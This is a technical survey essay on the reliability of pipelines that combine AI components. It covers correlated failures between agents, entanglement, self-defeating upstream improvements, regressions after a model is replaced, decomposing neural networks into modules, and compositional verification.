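The limits hold only if each stage's rate applies to the inputs that stage receives inside the pipeline, as with Hamlet and colleagues' failure rates for ordinary software. A language model that reads 99% of neatly typed invoices correctly may do worse on the parser's text if the parser mixes up the columns of a two-column page. It is harder to foresee which inputs will cause trouble for a trained stage than for ordinary software, because nobody wrote down which kinds of text the model can read.

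*Raven* (2026), a framework for combining AI agents, defines each step's success rate on the situations that arise after all the earlier steps have succeeded, so the rates can be multiplied without assuming independence. If the parser succeeds on 99% of invoices, and the language model succeeds on 98% of those, both succeed on 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.0%, of all invoices. But to measure the 98%, the engineer has to run the two stages together, and could then count how often both succeed. The separate rates still help the engineer find which stage loses the most invoices.

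### Backups that fail together

Failures that coincide are helpful in a chain where every stage has to succeed, but harmful when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often failures coincide when one AI agent hands its work to another. They ran 18,000 tasks and scored both agents with fixed rules, so no model's judgement affected the result. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed.

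Each agent in the same-model trials failed on about 39% of tasks. If one such agent backed up another and their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.39 × 0.39, or 15%, of tasks. With a 90% overlap in their failures, both would fail on about 37%, so the second agent would rarely succeed where the first failed.

Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent can make the second fail. But giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap significantly, so the shared model was at least part of the cause. Choosing that different model from another company made no significant further difference.

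### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers also want to improve one stage of a pipeline and be confident that the whole gets better. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, explains why trained parts make this difficult. A trained model adapts to the details of whatever it receives, including details that no interface specifies. The paper calls this entanglement and sums it up in the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

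The rule applies even inside a single model. If a model predicts late payments from ten facts about a supplier, and the distribution of one fact's values changes, retraining may change the weights on the other nine.

Even correcting a model's mistake can make the pipeline worse. Suppose the language model reports its confidence in each total, but the figures are too low, and totals marked 60% are right 95% of the time. The company notices that these invoices are nearly always fine and sets the rule checker to pay anything above 55%. After the provider corrects the confidence figures, totals marked 60% are right only 60% of the time, but the rule checker still pays those invoices.

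Sculley and colleagues also warn against fixing a model by training a second one to correct its output. The second model learns to correct the first one's habitual errors, so improving the first can make the combination worse. After several layers of such corrections, a team may be unable to improve any one model without harming the system. Other teams may also start using a model's output without telling its owners, for instance by reading it from a log file, so the owners don't know whom a change will affect.

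Ordinary code can also have hidden dependencies, like the prompt's reliance on two spaces between columns. But a compiler can trace which function calls which, while comparable tools for data were far less common when Sculley and colleagues wrote. One remedy they suggest is keeping a frozen copy of the old output until somebody has checked the new version. This costs money, and the copy gradually goes out of date.

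### Repairing an image captioner by hand

To find out which part of a pipeline to improve, one can replace its output with a better one and see what happens at the end. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three trained components:

1. A visual detector looks at the photograph and lists words for what it shows, each with a score.
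2. A language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the photograph.
3. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best one.

Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to judge the captions for 1,000 photographs. The workers found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. Other workers then repaired the output of one component at a time, for example by deleting objects that were not in the photograph, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the repaired output.

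| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all repairs | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

These are gains over the starting point of 18% for the detector, 3% for the language model and 27% for the reranker. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

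Correcting the list of activities made the captions slightly worse on average. The drop was only seven photographs in 1,000, which could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When the workers removed that word, the caption got worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and described a person instead.

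It can also be impossible to attribute an error to a single component. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image, and any of three components could have prevented the mistake. The detector gave the word a low score, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

The system is old, and a modern model can caption a photograph in one step, but the method carries over to any pipeline whose intermediate results people can read and correct. The full set of repairs and judgements cost only $1,850. However, the workers' repairs were probably better than the output of any component a team could build, so the gains show how much room there is for improvement, not how much a better detector would deliver.

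### Improvements that defeat themselves

The captioner's language model had learned to work with word lists of a certain quality, and nobody retrained it on the corrected ones. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that retraining doesn't always solve this problem. It defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves one model on its own test but worsens at least one model that uses its output, even after every such model has been retrained.

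To explain how this can happen, they compare the downstream model (the one that receives the output) with the best model anyone could build for its task. They split its extra error into three parts:

extra error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- Upstream error is what would remain even if the downstream model made the best possible use of the output it receives.
- Approximation error comes from using a type of model that is too simple to make the best use of that output.
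- Estimation error arises because training on a limited number of examples may not find the best model of the chosen type.

If the upstream model improves and the downstream model gets worse, at least one of the three must have grown. Wu and colleagues illustrate approximation error with a linear classifier, which separates two groups of points in a plane with a straight line. The same error can occur with points along a scale, where a linear classifier is a single cut-off.

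Suppose one model estimates the temperature of a room, and a second decides from the estimate whether the room is comfortable. There are three rooms:

| Room | True temperature | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| Comfortable | 20° | 40° | 20° |
| Hot | 30° | 30° | 30° |

The old estimates are badly wrong for the comfortable room, but the second model can still get every room right with the rule "comfortable if above 35°". The new estimates are perfect, but they put the comfortable room in the middle, where no single cut-off can separate it from both of the others. The second model will get at most two of the three rooms right, however long we retrain it. The upstream error is zero, because a model with two cut-offs could get every room right from the new estimates, so all of the loss is approximation error.

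A model with two cut-offs would need more examples to learn where to put them, and with too few, estimation error grows instead. Upstream error can grow when the upstream model discards information the downstream model needs. For example, a network that learns to separate cats from dogs more cleanly may start to represent all dogs alike, which ruins its output for a model that identifies breeds.

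### When two models feed a third

If a model relies on two upstream models, the best version of one depends on the other. Wu and colleagues therefore split the upstream error again. One part, the compatibility error, is the loss caused by the second upstream model not being the best match for the first.

For example, the company might use two fraud detectors and hold an invoice only if both flag it. Both detectors flag every fraudulent invoice. Detector A also flags genuine invoices from abroad, which are 10% of all invoices, and detector B also flags genuine handwritten invoices from domestic suppliers, which are 5%. Since they never flag the same genuine invoice, the program makes no mistakes.

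Then a new version of A stops flagging the foreign invoices but starts flagging the handwritten ones. A's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, yet the program now wrongly holds 5% of all invoices. Retraining the final step can't help, because the two detectors now always give the same answer. B hasn't changed, but it was ideal only in combination with the old A.

### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a more realistic system, like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two cameras and estimates how far each point has shifted between them. Nearby objects shift more, so the system can calculate distances from the shifts and build a three-dimensional picture. Separate models then detect cars and pedestrians in that picture.

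The researchers trained an old version of the first model to minimise errors in distance and a new version to minimise errors in the shift. On the test for shifts, the new version's average error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old one. They then retrained two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The last column uses perfect shifts for comparison.

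| Detector | Old | New | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Car detection got slightly worse, probably because of error from an earlier stage of the pipeline. The new version's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 farther away, where most cars are.

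The pedestrian results need a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new version was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and Wu and colleagues think this made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new version scored higher than the old one, 34.2 against 30.5 with Point-RCNN and 46.1 against 44.1 with Frustum PointNet.

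This supports their explanation, but the gain is smaller than it looks because only Frustum PointNet really benefited. Point-RCNN's best result with the new version (34.2) is no better than its best with the old one (34.4).

Perfect shifts helped every detector a great deal, so a large enough improvement in the input does help. Wu and colleagues also accept that upstream improvements often help in practice. Training all the models together can avoid some of these problems, but a company can't do that if it rents one of the models from a cloud provider.

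### Where groups of agents fail

In many newer pipelines, language-model agents pass text to each other. These interfaces are looser than the captioner's list of words, and researchers have tried to classify what goes wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied one classification, MAST, to agents that investigate faults in computer systems, because a single success rate doesn't show where the agents fail.

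MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST's data consist of 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks. Each group corresponds to a different place where a check could go: the task and role given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the test that decides whether the joint result is finished. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reproduces MAST's counts, in which 32.3% of failures are misalignments between agents, such as an agent going ahead with an ambiguous request when it should ask what was meant. In another 9.1%, a check approved a wrong result.

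Checks in the middle of a pipeline matter because later agents tend to treat what they receive as settled. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents working in sequence had to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the pipeline gave a confident answer. Each agent may have followed its instructions, but apparently none had been assigned to question the evidence.

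Other failures are more like the mix-up over cents and euros. *MASLab* (2025) examined a framework called AgentVerse, in which a model first has to list agents in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting mistakes caused 22% to 57% of the failures, depending on the test. This share is probably lower now, because newer models follow formats better and providers can enforce them.

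These classifications are more useful for finding faults than for predicting them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built its categories only from runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignore each other in half of those runs, that might be a cause of failure, but they might also do it just as often in successful runs. To establish a cause, researchers have to change one step and run the rest again, as Nushi and colleagues did. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained on examples made this way, partly by deliberately inserting faults, to find the step responsible for a failure.

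### Component scores and final results

Although entanglement makes improvements uncertain, component scores are still useful because better parts usually make a better pipeline. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) found that the final result often improves as each component does. A method based on this finding chose a model for each component separately and did 5% to 70% better than using the same model for all of them.

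Scores for separate stages can also show where a particular model fails. *QPipe* (2026) has agents write programs for quantum computers in eight phases, and tests three models on ten tasks. Claude had the best results from start to finish. DeepSeek's code usually compiled but often failed at later stages, and Llama failed at writing the code. Testing the pipeline with one model would therefore tell an engineer little about where it fails with another.

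A test of the final answer can miss a faulty part if the answer is right by luck. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the example of a help system that is supposed to answer from retrieved documents. A customer asks whether the Business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved text mentions only shared workspaces and priority support, but the model answers "yes" from its general knowledge. If the plan does include single sign-on, the test passes even though the answer didn't come from the retrieved text. The model will give a wrong answer if it does the same for a product that doesn't match its general knowledge.

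Removing a component and measuring how much the result drops is an easy way to find out whether the component helps. But *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that the drop is a poor measure of the component's quality, because removing it also changes how later components behave. In the captioning system, a weak detector would look better or worse depending on how well the reranker made up for its mistakes.

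### Replacing the language model

Companies can't always leave a working pipeline alone. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a commercial question-answering system, reports that the provider withdraws models roughly every 12 months, so every product built on them needs a replacement model.

Suppose the invoice program's old model misreads 4% of invoices, always by getting a single digit wrong. The three amounts then don't add up, so the rule checker holds the invoice. A new model misreads only 2%, but in half of those cases it copies all three amounts from last month's bill. Those amounts add up, so the rule checker approves the invoice. The new model makes half as many errors, but the company now pays the wrong amount on 1% of its invoices, up from none.

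A newer model can have a higher average score than an older one and still do worse on some questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and compared the success rates for every question. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. In the six comparisons where the newer model had the higher average, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions were reliably worse.

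Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models neither always succeeded nor always failed, so fewer answers may change in everyday work. The study tested single models, not pipelines, but one result is relevant to pipelines. On a test of following instructions, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5. Almost the entire drop disappeared when they used a looser scoring that forgives differences in formatting. A person reading Sol's answers might notice no loss, while a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

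*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looked at systems in which a model judges whether documents match a search. With one standard prompt, Llama 3.1 made more correct judgements than Llama 3, but it got 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements wrong. Switching from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements.

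*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably identifies, for every task and model, the answers most likely to have gotten worse, so retesting only those answers isn't a dependable way to save work. Running each case once with each model isn't enough either, because none of the 457 reliable changes Xu and Wu found across all their comparisons would have been statistically detectable from one answer per model. A company replacing its model therefore has to run a good sample of its own invoices through the entire program, several times each, and check the payments as well as the extracted amounts.

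### Guarantees that add up

Some researchers want to replace at least part of this testing with guarantees about individual components. In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) works out when an engineer can replace one component of an AI coding workflow without changing the final result. The theory treats each layer of the workflow as a step that turns an input into one of several possible outputs, each with some probability. People declare which differences don't matter at each interface. For example, they might count two sorting programs as equivalent if they return the same list for every input.

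A layer's defect is the largest change in its output probabilities when one input is swapped for an equivalent one. If one wording of a request leads to a correct program 90% of the time and an equivalent wording does so 87% of the time, the defect of the layer that writes the program is at least 0.03. Priami proves that the defects add up:

change in the chance of any final outcome ≤ starting difference + defect₁ + … + defectₙ

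Suppose an engineer rewrites a prompt, and the two versions differ by 0.01 in how the workflow interprets them. If the layer that writes code has a defect of 0.03 and the layer that checks it has a defect of 0.01, the chance of accepting a program changes by at most 0.05, the sum of the three numbers. If it was 90% before, it is now between 85% and 95%. This bound doesn't assume independence, but it limits only how much the behaviour changes. If the old workflow accepted wrong programs a third of the time, the new one may do so too, unless a separate check rules them out.

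The sum holds only if the declared equivalences account for everything that matters to whoever uses the result. In Priami's demonstration, two sorting programs return the same list, but one also overwrites the original. If people compare only the returned lists, the programs count as equivalent, and the budget leaves out the overwriting, which matters to a programmer who still needs the original.

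The defects are harder to measure. Each one is a worst case over all pairs of equivalent inputs, and tests can cover only some pairs. Suppose an engineer sorts a layer's outputs into two classes, right and wrong, and tests 20 pairs of inputs. By Priami's formula, measuring every difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 6,500 runs on each of the 40 inputs, or roughly 260,000 runs for one layer. Even if the tests show no difference, the engineer still has to allow 5 points for the layer, which adds up to 15 points for three layers. The model version, settings and tools must also stay the same throughout the tests.

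Priami tested the theory with small sorting programs and probabilities fixed in advance, and the calculations matched its predictions. Nobody has shown that the defects of a real language model are small enough for the sum to be useful.

Bhardwaj and colleagues start from measurements of the stages running on the same tasks. If the complete pipeline has run, they recommend counting its successes and calculating a confidence limit. If engineers have only partial records, a program can search for the lowest pipeline success rate consistent with them. In one four-stage dataset, the success rates of each stage and each pair of stages guaranteed that the whole pipeline succeeded at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the rates for every group of three raised this minimum to 41.2%. Such a guarantee applies only to the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of stages, so engineers need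 to measure again if they replace a model.

Limits on what agents can do are easier to combine than success rates. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of two payment providers under one budget. If one can pay out at most €60,000 and the other at most €40,000, the total can't exceed €100,000, no matter which models the agents use or how often they fail together. This guarantee requires ordinary code that enforces both limits and leaves the agents no other way to pay. The limits don't ensure that any single payment is correct, since an agent can send the whole €60,000 to the wrong supplier and stay within its limit.

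## Can one trained network be divided into separately checkable modules?

Nushi and colleagues could repair their image captioner one component at a time because people could read what each component passed to the next. An engineer whose language model confuses the tax with the total can't repair it this way. If the model could be divided into modules, the engineer might find the one that reads the tax, test it separately and leave the rest unchanged.

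Researchers have mostly tried to divide classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, because making one module per class is a natural way to divide them. A network that sorts a company's post into invoices, reminders and delivery notes would become three modules, each with a yes-or-no output for one kind of document.

### One module for each class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, divided small networks that recognise handwritten characters or pictures of clothes. To get a module for the digit 5 out of a network that recognises ten digits, their method takes three steps:

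1. Run the network on training images of a 5, and remove the connections of nodes that stay inactive.
2. Run it on images of other digits, and restore the connections it needs to recognise them. Without this step, what remains answers "5" to every image.
3. Merge the nine other outputs into a single one that means "not a 5".

All ten modules process each new image. If exactly one outputs yes, its digit is the result. Otherwise, the result is the digit of the most confident module.

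The restored connections make the modules more alike. Pan and Rajan measured this with the Jaccard index, which is 0 for two modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones:

overlap = what both modules use / what at least one of them uses

One version of their method kept the overlap below 0.1 for most networks, but the assembled modules averaged only 22.93% accuracy. The version they chose had overlaps between 0.40 and 0.75. Across 16 networks, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.01 percentage points, though individual results ranged from a loss of 2.14 points to a gain of 3.45.

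Pan and Rajan then tried to repair a network by replacing one module. They trained the network on only 500 examples of the digit 5 and 6,000 of every other digit, then replaced its module for 5 with one from a better network. Accuracy rose from 96.82% to 98.66%. Replacement helped less when no class had an obvious fault. In 40 other trials, they put a module from a deeper network into a shallow one, and accuracy rose in only 10.

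They also combined pairs of modules from the same network to make two-way classifiers. On average, these did as well as networks trained for the same task, but the one built from the shirt and T-shirt modules was right only 52.4% of the time, little better than guessing. A network trained on just those two classes was right 84.7% of the time.

Modules from different networks worked less well together. Pan and Rajan paired every digit with each of ten letters, and accuracy was 5.36 points lower on average than with purpose-trained networks. For the digit 1 and the letter I, accuracy was 57.0% instead of 96.3%. The two look alike, and the module for 1 came from a network that had only been trained to distinguish it from other digits. But resemblance between characters can't explain the whole average loss, because almost half of it comes from the ten pairs whose modules had the same position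 in their original networks' output lists, such as 3 and D. The way the test combined the modules may therefore have lowered the scores.

### Networks that reuse their weights

Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. Because a kernel applies the same weights everywhere, deleting a weight that a module doesn't need in one place would delete it everywhere else. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) therefore left the kernels intact and recorded which positions in a layer's output each module should ignore.

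On nine combinations of network and image collection, the assembled modules lost an average of 1.77 points of accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.6%. Pairs of modules from different image collections were 12.06 points less accurate than a purpose-trained network. Pan and Rajan reduced this gap to 7.63 points by adjusting each module with examples of the class it now had to reject. This makes the modules less independent, because a module needs adjusting for each new module it is paired with.

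Pan and Rajan's motivating example was Google's photo app, which had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan suggested replacing the faulty module instead, and tried this on a network with 202 classes. Replacing its gorilla module with one from a network they had trained for longer raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 27.2%. They concluded that replacing modules can solve the problem, but a test of the repair would have to count how often the network still mistakes people for gorillas, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

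Recurrent networks also reuse weights, applying the same ones at each step as they read a sentence word by word. Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, first removed the same connections at every step. For networks that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, this lowered accuracy by 75 to 85 points. When they chose separately for each step which connections to keep, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points.

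Imtiaz and colleagues produced modules that were hardly smaller than the original network. The overlap between a module and the original averaged 0.82 or 0.83. The researchers write that a high overlap is a sign of ineffective decomposition, because the modules then replicate the original, yet they describe their own modules as "significantly different" from it.

### Training a network to come apart

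An ordinary training procedure rewards only correct answers, so it has no reason to keep the classes apart. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, added a reward for separation. Their method attaches a small extra network to each convolutional layer. For every image, it produces a mask, a list with one number per kernel, and a kernel whose number is 0 has no effect on that image. Training then minimises

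classification error + α × cohesion loss + β × coupling loss

The cohesion loss is low when images of the same class have similar masks, and the coupling loss is low when images of different classes have different masks. The weights α and β set how much each loss counts.

Suppose the network that sorts the post has four kernels. Two invoices both have the mask (1, 1, 0, 0), and a reminder has (0, 1, 1, 0). Qi and colleagues compare masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for masks that point in the same direction and 0 for masks with no kernel in common. The two invoices have a similarity of 1, so their cohesion loss is 0. Each invoice shares one of its two kernels with the reminder, so their similarity and coupling loss are both 0.5. If training changes the reminder's mask to (0, 0, 1, 1), the coupling loss falls to 0. After training, the module for invoices keeps the kernels that more than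 90% of invoices use.

On four networks, the resulting modules kept an average of 14.58% of the kernels, and accuracy was 1.13 points lower than with ordinary training. CNNSplitter, an earlier method that divides networks after training, kept 56.76% of the kernels and lost 2.89 points of accuracy.

These two losses measure slightly different things. CNNSplitter's figure is for modules that had been separated and recombined, while Qi and colleagues' figure is for the complete network before they cut it. To reuse their modules, Qi and colleagues add a new output layer and train the result for a few more rounds. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) combined such modules without that extra training and found that accuracy dropped by more than 40%. They were promoting a competing method, but the fact that Qi and colleagues train further also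 suggests that the modules need it. If modules need joint training after assembly, earlier tests of the separate modules no longer apply to the result.

The competing method, MODA, acts directly on the activations, the numbers that nodes pass on, instead of using masks. It trains the network so that images of one class tend to activate the same nodes, images of different classes tend to activate different ones, and every image tends to activate few. In the best cases, the modules averaged 2.1% of the original network's size, and Ngo and colleagues report that they kept its accuracy without further training. When the researchers replaced weak modules with ones from stronger networks, accuracy rose by about 12% on average for the affected class and slightly for the other classes.

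All of these experiments used image classifiers that are small by current standards. *NeMo* (2025) attributes this partly to dividing networks by kernel, because Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are not built around kernels. It proposes dividing networks by neuron instead, since nearly all networks have neurons. Another option is to design the parts before training. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which contain several sub-networks and send each input to some of them. These methods don't help a company that rents a finished language model.

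### Same accuracy, different answers

Most of these studies judged a division by whether the assembled modules were as accurate as the original network. Lee and colleagues argue that this test is too weak, because the two can be equally accurate and still give different answers. If each sorts 950 of 1,000 letters correctly, they could be wrong about the same 50 letters, or they could be wrong about a different 50 each and disagree on 100.

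Disagreements are most likely near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the answer. A classifier calculates a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If a letter scores 4.1 as an invoice and 3.9 as a reminder, it is near the boundary, and removing a few neurons could easily reverse the order. If the scores are 9 and 1, the answer probably won't change.

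Lee and colleagues therefore set out a contract that a division has to meet, with limits that they chose for their experiments:

1. On inputs near the boundary, the assembled modules give a different answer from the original at most 10% of the time (0.1).
2. The overlap between any two modules is at most 0.5.
3. Every module leaves out at least 30% of the original network (0.3).

They can't calculate the distance to the boundary directly, so they use the gap between the two highest scores and test the 20% of inputs with the smallest gaps.

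The modules are copies of the network, one per class, with unchanged weights. In each copy, a trained mask switches off half of the neurons. The training data for the masks include artificial inputs very close to the decision boundary. These are made by altering an input until the network's answer changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between a version with the old answer and one with the new.

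### One pass in two language tasks

Lee and colleagues applied this method to a small version of BERT, a language network from 2018, on two tasks. The first was to sort DBPedia entries, which are short texts drawn from Wikipedia, into 14 categories, and the second was to sort AG News stories into four. On the DBPedia task, they also tried other ways of removing half of the network, including Wanda and MI, two existing methods for making networks smaller.

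| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Overlap | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, trained masks | 0.052 | 0.363 | Met |
| AG News, trained masks | 0.213 | 0.395 | Not met |
| DBPedia, Wanda on single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | Not met |
| DBPedia, Wanda on whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.989 | Not met |
| DBPedia, MI on whole neurons | 0.349 | 0.867 | Not met |

The contract needs a limit on overlap. Wanda, applied to single weights, produced 14 modules that agreed with the original network on 99% of the inputs near the boundary, but they were nearly identical copies of one smaller network. An engineer who wanted to change how the network recognises one category would find the same weights in all the other modules. But a limit on overlap isn't enough by itself. The AG News modules were distinct and half the original's size, but they changed about one answer in five near the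 boundary.

The AG News failure could easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy. The test covered the 20% of inputs closest to the boundary, and the answers disagreed on 21.25% of those, which is about 4% of all inputs. If some of the changed answers corrected the original's mistakes, the difference in accuracy would be even smaller.

On DBPedia, sampling error is unlikely to have decided the result. With about 14,000 inputs near the boundary, Lee and colleagues' formula adds a margin of

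√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 14,000)) ≈ 0.0115

to the measured disagreement, which gives 0.064, still well below 0.1.

Lee and colleagues conclude in their abstract that language Transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries" when divided. They base this on two tasks with the same small network, which passed on only one of them. They suggest that AG News may be harder because each of its four categories covers a broader range of texts, but they point out that the two tasks also differ in other ways. Their masks also removed half of the neurons, although the contract requires only 30%, so removing fewer might have led to a pass.

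Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration. Their modules overlapped in settings that preserved the answers, and separating them changed too many answers. Lee and colleagues report these results only as passes and failures, so it is unclear how close the networks came to passing. They conclude that the architecture determines whether a network can be divided. But DeiT is a Transformer, like BERT, so their different results may have more to do with the difference between images and text, or with these particular tasks.

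### Separate modules or spare capacity?

Even the pass on DBPedia may not mean that each category has its own part of the network. Each module keeps half of the neurons. Two random halves would share a quarter of all neurons and together cover three quarters, so their overlap would be 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. The largest overlap between any two DBPedia modules was 0.363, so the modules are about as distinct as random halves.

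The network may have so much spare capacity that many different halves can recognise the same category, and mask training may have settled on one of them. The starting point did matter. When Lee and colleagues began with a preference for neurons with large weights, the overlap rose to 0.922 and disagreement to 0.127. Applying the mask for one category to the module for another would reveal more. If the module still worked, the masks would not be specific to their categories.

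Experiments on larger models have not settled this question. In Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, some groups of neurons matter more for certain tasks, but related tasks share many of them. Some of these patterns also appear in untrained networks with random weights.

### What is a module supposed to do?

A module for the digit 5 has a specification that people can understand: answer yes if the image shows a 5. A tester can check it on labelled images without running the other nine modules, which isn't possible with an arbitrary group of neurons.

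But the specification omits two things that the assembled classifier relies on. The first is which inputs a module should reject. A module from a network that has seen only digits may be excellent at telling a 1 from a 7 but useless at telling a 1 from the letter I. In contract terms, the module's precondition is that the image shows a digit, and the reuse experiments with letters violated that precondition.

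The other is the scale of the scores. When several modules output yes, the one with the highest confidence score is chosen, so their scores have to be comparable. As in a pipeline, a better part can make the whole worse. A new invoice module may make fewer mistakes but give them such high scores that they override correct answers from the reminder module.

Lee and colleagues' contract doesn't fill these gaps, because it compares the assembled modules with the original network rather than with the correct answers. Modules that faithfully reproduce the network also reproduce its mistakes, just as a faithful translation of an old program keeps the program's bugs.

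The contract also sets no limit on how much a single module may differ from the original. In the DBPedia division that passed, the worst module differed from the original on 50.72% of the inputs near the boundary, while the best differed on 1.65%. The assembled classifier still passed because its answer depends on the scores of all 14 modules, so the others can make up for the worst one. An engineer who reused that module in another classifier would lose this protection. To support reuse, the contract would also need a limit for each module.

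Parnas wanted each module to hide a decision that was likely to change. Pan (2022), in *Decomposing deep learning models into modules*, applied this test to neural networks by searching public code repositories for changes that developers make to trained models. Pan found eight types of change, and decomposition could confine five of them to fewer modules. Having one module per class suits changes such as adding or removing a class. A language model that mixes up tax and total is a harder case, because it writes text and has no output class for "reads the tax". The translation networks that Imtiaz and colleagues divided are closer to a language model, but each module handles a whole translation task, such as English to French, rather than a step in translating a sentence.

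### Circuits as candidate modules

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks produce their answers, look for ways to divide a network that don't depend on a list of classes. One such division is a circuit, a set of nodes and connections that carries out a behaviour such as closing a quotation mark. A circuit could be a module for one step of a task, which is what the engineer with the tax problem needs.

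A circuit is faithful if it accounts for the behaviour that researchers attribute to it. They can test this by fixing the rest of the network at its average values and checking whether the behaviour survives, and by disabling the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A circuit that passes both tests is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour on the inputs tested. It may still do other jobs on other inputs, and the rest of the network, when no longer fixed, may interfere with it. An engineer therefore can't necessarily replace a faithful circuit safely.

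Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce well-separated parts. Golechha et al. (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, found existing networks "highly unclusterable", meaning they don't split into groups of nodes that researchers can study independently. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a penalty on interactions between groups. The groups learned smaller, separate circuits for the different classes.

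In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described a related approach for language models. They trained Transformers with most of the weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then removed everything that a simple task didn't need. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Some of the remaining circuits were small enough for a person to follow connection by connection. But models with fewer nonzero weights were less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is less than a hundredth of the number in Mistral 7B.

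## Can a guarantee cover a system in which one part is a neural network?

A verifier can work with pieces of a network that mean nothing to a person. It can split the network between any two layers, as long as it can prove something about the numbers that pass between them. Each block of layers then gets a contract stating that inputs within one set of ranges produce outputs within another. The output ranges proved for one block become the precondition of the next, as in Hoare's rule of composition.

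### Bounds from layer to layer

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1. Two units in its first block compute a = x and b = 1 − x, and the next block adds them. The true output is always 1. But the first block's contract states only that

0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1

For the next block, the contract implies only that the sum of a and b is between 0 and 2. An engineer who tries to prove that the output stays below 1.5 will fail, even though the property is true, because the contract allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which never happens.

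The interface is missing a relation between the units. More precise ranges wouldn't help, because each unit can take every value from 0 to 1. Adding a + b = 1 to the first block's postcondition is enough to prove that the next block's output is exactly 1. The code stays the same, as it did when `isqrt` got a stronger contract. But a real layer may pass on thousands of numbers, with too many possible relations to record them all, and any relation the contract omits makes the ranges wider in every later block.

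In 2025, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presented CoVeNN, a tool that verifies image networks block by block. An existing verifier first calculates a safe range for every number that crosses a cut. If these ranges are too wide to prove the property, CoVeNN tries to narrow them. The paper gives an example with two units:

1. The verifier proves that the units stay within −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, which is too wide for the next block's proof.
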